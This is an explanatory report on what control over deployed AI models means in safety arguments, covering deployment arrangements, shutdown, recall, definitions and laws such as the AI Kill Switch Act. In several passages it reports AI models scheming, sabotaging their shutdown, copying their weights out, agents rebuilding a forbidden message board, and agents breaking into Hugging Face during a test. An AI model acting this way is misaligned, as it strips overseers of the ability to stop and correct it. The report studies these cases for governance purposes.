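# What control over a deployed AI model should mean in safety arguments

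## Where a deployed AI model runs and what it means to control it

An AI model is software that developers train by running a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers until they turn inputs, such as text or camera images, into useful outputs. A deployed model is one in use for real work. Controlling a deployed model means being able to decide what happens to it, such as who may use it or whether it keeps running.

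People mostly claim control when they have to show that a deployment is safe, and they often mean different things by it. For example, in the 2026 court dispute over Anthropic's model Claude on US military networks, Anthropic denied having any "kill switch" for deployed copies (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). The government argued in a filing that the company could disable or alter the model (quoted in The News, *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*).

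### One request, from the user to the model and back

Training produces numbers called the model's weights, which are stored in a file that people can copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) stresses that this file is also a tool, since on the right computer it can write essays or sort social media posts. Anyone who has the weights and suitable machines can run the model. Running it to produce outputs or actions is called inference.

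When a user types a question into an app built on Claude, the app sends the text to a data centre, along with an access key that identifies the account. Before reaching the model, the text passes through the serving stack, the software around the weights that handles accounts, access keys, routing, filters, logs and version settings. This software can check the key, count the request against a quota and refuse it if it breaks a rule. It then picks a group of servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company runs Claude on three families of chips and keeps separate pools of servers for short and very long inputs.

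Inference happens on those servers. The model is too large for one chip, so Anthropic spreads it over tens of them. The chips calculate a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The software discards the least likely tokens, typically keeping just enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the probability, and randomly picks one of those it kept. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. None of this changes the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, notes that a single deployment may serve millions of requests with the same weights loaded throughout.

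The answer returns through the serving stack, which may filter and log it, and appears on the user's screen. Some outputs are commands to run code or change a record. Software outside the model carries out these commands, so an organisation can place a checkpoint before they run. The checkpoint's position matters because, as Lim (2026) points out in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, a monitor that flags a dangerous command after the software has executed it can support an audit but cannot stop the command.

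A deployed model's behavior depends on its serving stack, the software and hardware that run it, as well as on its weights. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced three bugs into the software around Claude. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic attributed the problems solely to infrastructure bugs. Anyone who can change the serving stack can therefore change what users get, on purpose or by accident, without retraining the model.

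### Five places a model can run

In what follows, the developer trains the model, the host manages the machines it runs on, and the operator puts it to use. One organisation may fill all three roles.

| Arrangement | Developer | Host | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The company that trained the model | The same company, often on machines it rents | The company itself, or a customer who builds on the service |
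| Commercial cloud | The company that trained the model | The cloud company | The cloud company's customer |
| Customer's air-gapped network | The company that trained the model | The customer | The customer |
| Device in the field | The company that trained the model | Whoever runs the device | Usually the same party |
| Open weights | The company that published the weights | Anyone who downloads them, or a hosting firm they choose | Anyone who downloads them |

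A developer has the most ways to control a model when it runs the model on its own service. It can vet users, set quotas, ban particular uses, watch for violations and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. But it may not own the hardware, because developers rent much of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *CloakLM* describes how developers who rent machines keep the software stack but give up physical control of the hardware.

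The customer has less control over the model. In Lim's example, a national payments operator uses a vendor's model to sort disputed transactions. The operator reaches the model through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. It runs its own business process, can usually keep logs of inputs and outputs, and can build its own checkpoint before any action. But the vendor controls the weights, the serving stack and the timing of updates, and may change the model after the operator has finished testing it.

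A model on a commercial cloud looks similar to the user, but its developer has less access to it. Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers, keeps each developer's models in accounts that Amazon staff own and operate. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Amazon copies the developer's software into those accounts after delivery, and that the developer has no access to the accounts, the logs or the customers' prompts. Some developers require human review of how customers use their models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon does this review and does not share the content with the developers. Fixes can also reach Bedrock later than other services. Anthropic deployed its fix for the routing bug on September 4. The fix had reached Anthropic's own service and Google's cloud by September 16, but was still being rolled out on Bedrock when Anthropic published its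 account.

An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so someone has to physically carry the model's weights in. In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, installed OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer. An OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to a Vox report quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Researchers from Los Alamos and two other national laboratories share the machine, which is on a classified network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). A classified network is not necessarily air-gapped in the strict sense. If it is, no requests pass through the developer's servers, and someone has to carry in each new version of the model.

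Robots and vehicles make up most of the device cases. Cars and many robots cannot count on a good connection, so their software has to work without one. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that runs on the robot itself and needs no network. Adapting it to a new two-armed robot takes a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples. If a device reconnects now and then, a developer or fleet manager can reach it at those times, but nobody can reach it remotely in between.

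The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss. Users run these models on machines they choose and may retrain them, and OpenAI does not offer them through its own API. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models at the inference stage, notes that when a model runs on a private computer with no network supervisor, outsiders have no common means of monitoring it.

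One model can run under several of these arrangements at once. Customers reach Claude through Anthropic, Amazon and Google, and the US military has had copies (separately stored sets of the weights) on its own networks. The question "Who controls Claude?" therefore has an answer only for a specific copy.

### Five actions that "control" runs together

Observing a model means knowing which copies are running and what they do. Even a developer that hosts its own model may observe less than outsiders assume. For example, Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read users' conversations, and this slowed the search for the 2025 bugs.

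Restricting a model means limiting who can use it or what they can do with it, while the deployed copy keeps running for everyone else. Examples include closing an account, filtering outputs, and adding a checkpoint that blocks payments above a certain size.

Shutting down a model means stopping its running copies. Cutting the power to one data centre stops only the copies there. The weights also remain on disk, so anyone who holds them can start the model again.

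Modifying a model means changing how its copies behave, either by loading new weights or by altering the software around them. Training a better version does not change a copy already running on a customer's own hardware. If the weights are open, anyone can modify a copy, including people who want to remove the safeguards.

Recalling a model means getting back or disabling copies already handed over. This is usually the hardest of the five. Shevlane argues that people cannot unshare information and that those who receive it can pass it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that recall is impossible for published weights. Developers who hand over private copies have partial substitutes for recall, such as expiring licence keys, but Shevlane expects these to be less secure than keeping the model on a server.

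Having one of these powers is poor evidence of having another. Amazon can shut down a Bedrock copy of a model it had no part in training. OpenAI can train a successor to gpt-oss and still be unable to stop downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

All five are technical abilities, and someone still has to be in a position to use them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability for advanced AI, distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to do so. A night-shift technician, for example, may be able to pull a plug but lack permission to do it.

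### Four accounts of who is in control

Public debate tends to assume that a model is controlled by either the company that runs it or whoever holds its weights. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* attributes this tendency to the technical designs now in common use. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 commentary, instead divides control by decision, assigning training and release to developers, and permissions and deployment to the firms that build products. Four accounts of control cover most of what people mean by the term, and a model on Amazon Bedrock shows how they differ.

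Physical control means possessing the machines and storage media and being able to disconnect or seize them. Amazon and whoever runs its data centres have physical control of a Bedrock model.

Infrastructural control is the ability to operate the serving stack, which lets the operator allow, restrict, filter or stop use of the model, or replace it. Amazon also has most of this control, though each customer decides which of its own staff get access.

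Informational control means controlling who has copies of the weights and knowing where those copies run and what they do. A developer can have the control without the knowledge. On Bedrock, for example, the developer chose to give Amazon a copy but cannot see the prompts or the logs.

Control through training is the ability to shape how a model behaves by training it or its replacement. The developer has this control, but a newly trained version changes nothing on Bedrock until Amazon installs it.

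Researchers also use "AI control" more narrowly, for measures meant to keep a possibly hostile model from doing harm, whatever its intentions.

### Why safety arguments rely on the off switch

A safety argument is a structured case, with evidence, that a deployment's risk is acceptable. It is natural to include "We can turn it off" in one, because testing before deployment cannot anticipate everything. Shevlane notes that a technology's effects are hard to forecast and depend on conditions that change later, such as which other tools become available. A party that can stop the model can respond to failures it did not predict, provided it notices them and acts, and the argument can then set a limit on how long a failure lasts.

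OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could neither add safeguards nor revoke access once it had released the models. Its safety argument therefore had to rest on what it could establish before release. To test what an attacker could do, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology, chemistry and hacking. Its internal safety group concluded that the retrained model stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold. OpenAI also compared the retrained model's biological abilities with those of existing open models, and found that on most tests at least one of them came close.

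An off switch eases that burden only partly, because somebody has to notice the problem first. The bug that put stray characters into Claude's answers went live on August 25, on servers whose software Anthropic ran itself. Anthropic could have rolled it back at any time but did so only on September 2. Some harm is also done before anyone can act. *Who Can Say No?* argues that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if people can intervene before it becomes irreversible.

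In a safety argument, a control claim must state who can do what to which copies of the model, within what time, and under what conditions. "We can turn it off" doesn't specify who "we" are, which copies "it" covers, whether turning off means closing an account or stopping a machine, how long this would take, or under what conditions it would be possible.

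## Stating a control claim: definitions in research and law

The claim "We control the model" adds nothing to a safety argument because it is too vague to prove wrong. If a copy keeps running after the developer tries to stop it, the developer can reply that it meant other copies or a slower stop. A useful control claim gives details that an outsider could check and find wrong, such as which copies the developer can stop and how quickly.

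### Seven blanks

Besides the party, the action, the copies of the model and the time limit, anyone claiming control has to specify what evidence the party would act on, whose permission it would need and what resistance it would face.

| Blank | What goes in it | An answer that leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A post or team that exists and has someone on duty | "We" |
| Can do what | Observe, restrict, shut down, modify or recall | "Control" |
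| To which copies | Where the copies are, and which ones the claim leaves out | "The model" |
| How fast | A time limit, and the event that starts the clock | "At any time" |
| On what evidence | What the party has to see before it acts, and where it would see it | "If there is a problem" |
| With whose permission | Everyone whose approval or cooperation the action needs | "We are able to" |
| Against what resistance | The people, faults or model behavior that the action can overcome | "Reliably" |

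People often have less precise control than they assume. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts a case from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could cut off access but had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A week earlier, the claim "we can restrict who uses the model" would have sounded true, although Anthropic could restrict use by account but not by nationality.

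A time limit needs a starting point. The stray-character bug in Claude, for example, ran for eight days before Anthropic rolled it back. Counting from the order to roll back would presumably give a much shorter time, and both figures would be accurate. For a safety argument, the longer one usually matters more because the harm starts with the fault.

The time limit also needs an end point. Perez notes that after a model stops producing output, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. Stopping the model does not undo messages already sent or payments already made. A claim should specify whether "stopped" means that the model has stopped producing output or that its last instruction has been carried out.

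Permission covers authority inside the organisation and cooperation from outside it. For example, any developer's claim about replacing a model on Bedrock should include Amazon's cooperation. Legal authority was missing in most of the AI incidents where Perez judged a stop possible but absent, and authority is easy to overlook when the technical controls work.

Resistance may come from a customer who wants to keep working, an attacker with a stolen access key, or the model itself. During OpenAI's internal tests between May and July 2026, AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, set up a message board they were not supposed to have. According to *Who Can Say No?*, OpenAI wiped the board and rebuilt the service behind it, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. OpenAI had the power to remove the board but, at that point, lacked the separate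 power to keep it removed.

### One vague sentence, rewritten as five

In this invented example, a developer runs its model on its own service and has delivered one copy to a government agency's air-gapped network. Its safety argument contains the sentence "We control the model and can shut it down at any time." Five sentences could replace it, one for each action "control" might mean.

1. Observe: "At any hour, and without asking anyone, the monitoring team can list every copy running on our own service within ten minutes, using server records that the model cannot alter. It cannot see the agency's copy."
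2. Restrict: "When a misuse alert names an account on our own service, the duty engineer can block it within five minutes, without approval and whether or not the customer objects. The block will not stop someone who opens a new account under a false name."
3. Shut down: "Once the head of security has seen one confirmed report of serious harm and given the order, two duty engineers can stop every copy on our own service within thirty minutes, even if an agent built on the model is trying to start new copies."
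4. Modify: "After a failed safety test, and with the head of research's approval, the release team can replace the weights on our own service within six hours, even if customers ask to keep the old version. The agency's copy changes only when the agency's administrators install a version that we have carried to them, and they may refuse."
5. Recall: "We cannot recall the agency's copy. The contract obliges the agency to delete it within thirty days of our written notice, but we would have only the agency's word that it had done so."

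Each of these five sentences could turn out to be false. An inspector might find a copy still answering requests thirty-one minutes after the shutdown order, or discover that only one engineer works nights. Even the admission about recall could be wrong, for example if someone had built an expiring licence key into the agency's software and whoever wrote the claim didn't know. Together the sentences commit the developer to much less than the original did. The developer may not like publishing them, but a reviewer can now see that nearly all its control is limited to its own service.

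Even a fully specified control claim needs support. *Who Can Say No?* says a checkable answer about stopping AI should contain four things: an identifiable person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation. "The head of security" is too vague by that standard, because others must be able to question a specific person afterwards. An honest admission that nobody has yet used or tested the stop would be acceptable. The paper also advises against treating the number of stops as a score, and says it is more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge.

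### What researchers mean by control

Academic definitions of control fill only some of the blanks. The account by Perez, a law professor, fills the most. Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" misleads lawmakers because it suggests a device with two positions, when stopping a system also requires someone with the right to stop it and adequate grounds for doing so.

Perez therefore divides the problem into four dimensions:

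- Technical affordances are the physical possibilities: what people can stop, at which point, how quickly, and with what damage to things that depend on it.
- Interruption authority is the right to stop something, including over another party's objection.
- Epistemic triggers are the signals or evidence that justify a stop.
- Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop.

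Standing is the item that a person filling in the template would probably miss. In the June 2026 case, the government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. According to Perez, the dispute was mainly about who should make the final decision on the models' safety. The evidence blank should therefore name the person who decides whether the evidence is enough. If two parties might disagree, it should also state whose view prevails during the dispute.

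Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" much more narrowly, only for operational and technical measures that people take before or during deployment to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for reviews after the fact and for anything at the level of policy or governance. They start partly from Herman's 1981 definition, from management research, of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action".

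Under this definition, a weekly review of the logs is oversight, and so is making a company pay for the harm it causes. An alarm that alerts staff to odd behavior is also oversight, but it prevents nothing unless someone who hears it can intervene. Any claim that a model is observed therefore needs a second claim that someone can act on what the observer sees. By contrast, training a model before release to refuse certain requests counts as control.

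*Who Can Say No?* treats the authority to decide as half of control, whereas Manheim and Homewood would class a board's power to order a shutdown as oversight. In practice the label matters little as long as a safety argument covers both the ability to act and the right to use it. The danger is that two reviewers could approve the claim "the company has control" when one has checked only the servers and the other only the organisation chart.

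Manheim and Homewood also show that whether something counts as oversight or control can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Their example is an automated factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the line if the two are treated as separate systems, but is part of how the system controls its output if they are treated as one. The same question applies to a model and its output filter. A developer that claims to prevent a certain kind of output usually means the weights together with the serving stack, so the claim does not cover anyone who runs the same weights without the filter.

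Under principles the US Defense Department issued in 2020, AI systems should be "governable", meaning that agencies should be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" (quoted in Pistillo and Stix, 2025, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*). This definition specifies the party, the action and the evidence. The party is the agency that deploys the system, so a model can be governable even if its developer has no access to the military network, provided the agency can switch the model off itself. The principle sets no time limit and assumes that someone will notice the unintended behavior.

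Pistillo and Stix worry most that models will resist control. They define scheming as pursuing goals that people did not intend while hiding those goals or the abilities used to pursue them. A scheming model might conceal the behavior that should trigger a switch-off, then obstruct the switch-off itself. In controlled simulations, models have tried to sabotage their shutdown mechanism and to copy their weights to what they took to be outside servers. Pistillo and Stix recommend that agencies test governability by attacking the control measures as well as probing the model. They also want agencies to write down what counts as a pass before testing, so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the results.

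Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer the widest definition. A person or group is in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, power over an AI model matters only as a means to those goals. For example, a hospital might be able to shut down its triage model within a minute but have nobody left who can sort patients by hand. It would control the model in Herman's sense but would have lost control of triage in Chin and colleagues' sense. They stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A safety argument for the hospital would need to address control of both the model and triage.

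Their definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. A year without misuse is therefore weak support for "we can prevent misuse" if nobody tried to misuse the model. The definition also requires a party to achieve its goal reliably. This takes what Chin and colleagues call requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including the ability to act often enough. A team that blocks accounts by hand may be able to handle one abusive customer but not ten thousand accounts.

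None of these definitions makes the number and location of copies part of control. Perez comes closest by including the point at which a stop takes effect. The others mostly refer to "the system", as though there were only one. That works for a train or a factory but not for a model with several copies, so anyone making a control claim will have to specify how many copies there are and where they are, without much help from the literature.

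### What existing laws require

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding halt requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two sets of Chinese measures and two Korean framework acts. Perez counted a provision if it lets an authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires a system's design to include the ability to halt. Perez excluded measures against a single user and laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. Perez says the list is probably not exhaustive, and several of the enacted instruments were not yet in force.

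Of the seven, only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean act provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four act on a service or on someone's use of it. The table compares some of these laws with two bills: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Congress has not passed.

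| Law or bill | Who acts | Action | What it reaches | Time limit | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | "Full shutdown" | The training run, the model, and derivatives the developer controls | "Promptly" | Conditions that the developer sets in advance |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A human overseer at the organisation using the system | Intervene, or halt the system "in a safe state" | A high-risk AI system | None | The overseer's judgment |
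| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Whoever receives a government agency's request | Emergency shutdown | The technology and the services it provides | None | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers | Fix, suspend or recall | The AI system | "Promptly" | A serious incident |
| California AI Transparency Act | The provider of the system | Revoke a customer's licence | That customer's use of a modified system | 96 hours | The provider discovers that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI content |
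| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | A "covered entity" | Stop inference, end or suspend access, shut down | The entity's "covered technology" | None for the stop itself | A "covered incident", for an emergency order |

California's transparency law sets the only exact deadline, and it concerns a licence. A customer that loses its licence must stop using the system, and the state can sue if it doesn't. But the law gives the provider no technical means of stopping the customer's copy, so the provider may have only a legal right if the customer runs that copy on its own machines.

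SB 1047 had the most detailed account of what a shutdown should cover. Its shutdown duty extended to derivatives (versions made from the original model, for example by retraining it), but only to those "controlled by the developer". This makes the definition partly circular, because a developer had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it already controlled. A derivative that a stranger had downloaded and retrained fell outside the duty. The limit was realistic, but it meant that a developer could comply fully while the copies most likely to lose their safeguards kept running. A company that cites this kind of "full shutdown" capability in a safety argument should therefore list the derivatives it covers.

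Two other parts of SB 1047 are worth borrowing. The bill would have required developers to state in advance the conditions under which they would order a shutdown, which fills in the evidence blank before anyone has a motive to leave it empty. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include some systems used in hiring and in critical infrastructure. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets a human overseer interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The overseer works for the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation using the system. Evidence that the provider built the button therefore doesn't show that the provider could press it. Perez points out that public authorities have no power over the button either, and that the Act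 never defines a safe state.

The provider may also change. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties under the Act. The original company then owes it information and reasonable technical access. Perez warns that this can move the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system. For example, a firm that sells a hiring tool built on another company's model might be the legal provider without having access to the servers that run the model. Other articles require deployers to suspend a risky system and providers to disable or recall one that breaks the rules, but none of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

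The Act separately lets the European Commission require providers of general-purpose models, which other companies build into many systems, to restrict, withdraw or recall them. If a provider fails to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the model's weights are openly available, the Commission could fine the developer but could not bring about a recall.

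The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive uses "manufacturer's control" for a different purpose, to help determine how long a manufacturer remains liable for defects in a product it has sold. A manufacturer keeps control in this sense as long as it can supply software updates or upgrades, either itself or through someone else. A developer that can supply a new version to a customer with an air-gapped network, but cannot install it, would seem to meet this test even though it cannot modify the customer's copy. If a developer writes "we can update the model whenever necessary" to reassure a safety reviewer, that sentence could also be evidence against the developer in a liability case.

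All these laws focus on models, systems and services. Perez found no instrument in force that covers the servers a deployment runs on, the processors inside them or the electricity supply, and none that provides for stopping an agent at several of these points at once. This matters because the agent's own program and the model behind it often run on different companies' servers, so stopping one leaves the other running.

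Company policies do not fill these gaps. Perez compared the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Microsoft's general standard for responsible AI, and found that none of them requires developers to build in the ability to interrupt a running model. In its standard, Microsoft does ask its developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off features, and how long each would take to reach every endpoint. This covers speed better than almost any of the statutes does.

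### Reading the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so anyone relying on the exact wording of a clause should check it against the introduced version.

The bill would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to make rules within 90 days of enactment. Under those rules, companies within its scope would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

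- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the technology down.

The bill lists stopping inference and shutting down separately but defines neither, so it is unclear what a shutdown involves beyond stopping inference. The four abilities amount to restricting a model and shutting it down. Modifying a model, such as by disabling one of its capabilities or moving an operation to an earlier version, appears only in a longer list of graduated measures that the Secretary must consider requiring. Recall does not appear at all. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill requires companies to be able to "throttle" their systems, but slowing a system down is also one of the measures that the Secretary need only consider.

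Under a separate emergency power in the bill, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, including any of the four actions listed, after determining that a covered incident has occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system's concealment of its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The incident must already have happened, so the power is narrower than the one Lieu's office describes, which covers any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

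A company that receives an order would have to act "as soon as practicable" to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the system's records of its own operation), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review. On this point the bill goes well beyond the EU Act. However, it sets no deadline for the stop itself. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

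Preserving the weights makes sense because investigators may need to find out why the model behaved as it did. But a safety argument that relies on a shutdown order should list the preserved weights as a remaining copy and state who guards them.

The definition of a covered entity is where the bill gets difficult. An entity has to meet all of these conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one. A covered technology is an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million.
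- It makes the technology available to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Lieu's office calls the companies the bill would bind "developers", but the definition doesn't mention training a model. A cloud company that hosts someone else's model could meet every condition. A developer that only hands over weights seems to meet neither of the first two conditions, since the recipient operates the model and a delivered file is not a hosted service. The words "other similar mechanism" leave some room for argument, but it would be hard to argue that handing over a file is similar to a service the supplier runs. A developer that gives its weights away may not earn enough from them to qualify anyway.

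The bill is harder to apply to companies that both run a service and deliver copies of their models to customers. A developer such as Anthropic could fall under the bill because it operates a large commercial service. It would then have to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", but the bill doesn't specify which copies. If the phrase covers every copy, the developer would have to be able to stop copies on air-gapped networks that it cannot reach. It would need to build some kind of off switch into each copy it delivers, or stop delivering them. If the phrase covers only the copies that the developer runs, it would have no duty to be able to stop the delivered ones. The customer might have no duty either, because an agency that runs a copy for its own staff offers no service to others and earns nothing from it. The narrower reading seems more workable,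 but it excludes the copies that a developer has the most trouble stopping.

The definition also covers companies that build large products on a model they access through another company's service. Such a company could not stop inference on its supplier's servers or preserve weights it never had. A lawyer TechTarget interviewed thought Congress might refine the bill to clarify that it concerns the firms that make the technology available. The lawyer expected the $500 million threshold to exclude ordinary deployers in any case.

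After enactment, the bill would require the Secretary to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days and every year after that, considering, among other factors, how companies make their weights available. A future rule could therefore cover developers that only deliver weights, but it could not give them a way to stop the copies they have already delivered.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that helped prompt it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach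 began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. One could argue that the agents left the test when they reached another company's systems, but the bill does not settle this.

At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. For now, no US federal law requires a developer to be able to stop a deployed model, so a safety argument should not cite the bill as a legal requirement. A customer that wants the power to stop a model can ask for it by contract, and TechTarget reports that some companies have begun adding such terms to their agreements with AI vendors.

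## Checking physical control: who holds the machines

A customer that runs a model on its own machines can stop it without a contract term, by turning the machines off. Under the physical account of control, whoever holds the hardware and the storage media controls the copies on them. Physical control is useful in a safety argument because cutting the power does not depend on software the model might have altered. But the party claiming control can cut the power only to machines that it, or someone who takes its orders, can physically reach.

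### How possession of o3 passed to Los Alamos

For example, possession passed to a customer when OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI had announced that it would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or another model from the same series on the lab's Venado supercomputer, and the lab confirmed in August 2025 that o3 was running there.

If the laboratory had used o3 only through OpenAI's own service, OpenAI could have ended that use by closing the laboratory's account, but this would not affect weights stored on Venado. The laboratory can power down the machine, disconnect it or erase the weights. If Venado's network is air-gapped, OpenAI can do none of these things without the laboratory's help. Los Alamos cannot stop the copies of o3 that OpenAI kept.

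"Los Alamos" is still too vague an answer to the question of who can stop the model. The company Triad National Security manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. The authority to switch the model off could lie with the company, the agency or the team that runs the computer. In its announcement, the laboratory did not say who may delete the weights or how they arrived. According to a press account, the weights arrived on drives in locked briefcases. Unless somebody has since wiped or destroyed those drives, they hold another copy of the weights.

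### Four steps for checking a site

A check of physical control starts with a list of every site and device that stores the weights. This includes the servers that answer users, standby machines, test servers, backups, delivery drives, and any robots or vehicles with the model on board. Each entry should name the owners of the building, the machine and the disks, which may be three different companies. The list should also show which machines depend on the same things. The chip maker NVIDIA defines a failure domain as a set of resources that can fail together because they share something, such as a power source, a network switch or a building. A reviewer can use failure domains to work out which machines would go down if someone deliberately cut off a shared resource, just as engineers can use them to work out the effects of an accident.

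Software can produce part of this list. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, for example, puts a small program on each server that contains GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. NVIDIA says the owner can then view its machines grouped by location. The tool covers only enrolled machines, so a reviewer should compare its output with purchase records and the equipment actually in the racks.

The next check is who can cut the power and who can cut the network at each site. Cutting the power stops inference. If only the network is cut, remote users lose access, but the model keeps running and an agent can still use any tools at the same site. A robot with the model on board may keep working as before. Data centres usually have batteries and generators that take over when the mains supply fails, and often several network links, so whoever makes either cut needs to know about all of them.

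Cutting power to the machine also stops everything else running on it. Venado supports other national security research, such as studies of how plutonium ages, so anyone thinking of switching it off to stop o3 would also have to consider the effect on that research.

Someone must also be responsible for shutting off the machines, since people who can reach a switch may not think it is their job to use it. Perez recounts an accident in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

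AI developers may have a similar gap. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses published safety frameworks, other company documents and laws to reconstruct how a typical leading developer governs its models. These sources mention an authority to pause or restrict a model but do not identify who would exercise it. The paper acknowledges that companies may have assigned the job internally, and a reviewer with access to the company can ask who has it.

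The third step is to find out what would start the model again. A server may switch itself on when the power returns and launch the model automatically. Software called an orchestrator keeps a set number of servers running the model and starts a replacement when one goes offline. Companies install these tools so that a fault doesn't interrupt the service, but they respond to a deliberate shutdown in the same way. Someone therefore has to turn off the automatic restart before cutting the power. The orchestrator may be at a different site and run by a different team.

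Finally, staff need to secure the stored weights, because cutting the power leaves them on the disks. Staff can lock the disks away, or wipe them if investigators don't need the weights as evidence. If the disks hold only an encrypted version of the weights and the decryption key is somewhere else, whoever holds the key can also prevent a restart by withholding it. The control claim should then name who holds the disks and who holds the key, since a restart requires both. These measures don't affect copies that someone has already taken elsewhere.

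### A model at three sites

Suppose a developer runs its model at three sites with automatic failover, so the other sites take over when one fails. The developer owns Site A. Site B is a rented hall where the developer owns the servers and the landlord runs the power supply. Site C belongs to a cloud company. Each site has fifteen servers with the weights on their disks. Ten run the model and five are on standby. The thirty running servers are just enough to answer every request.

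The developer then finds a dangerous fault in the model and cuts off Site A. The table shows the result of this and some other choices.

| Action | Running at A | Running at B | Running at C | Total running | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | All |
| Cut the network at A | 10, out of contact | 15 | 15 | 40 | All |
| Cut the power at A | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 | All |
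| Cut the power at A and B | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | Half |
| Turn off failover, then cut the power at A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | Two-thirds |
| Cut the power at all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Cutting the network at Site A makes things worse. The ten servers there keep running, but the orchestrator loses contact with them and starts the ten standby servers at the other sites, so forty servers run the model instead of thirty. If agents at Site A were in the middle of tasks, their replacements may start the same tasks again and, for instance, order the same goods twice.

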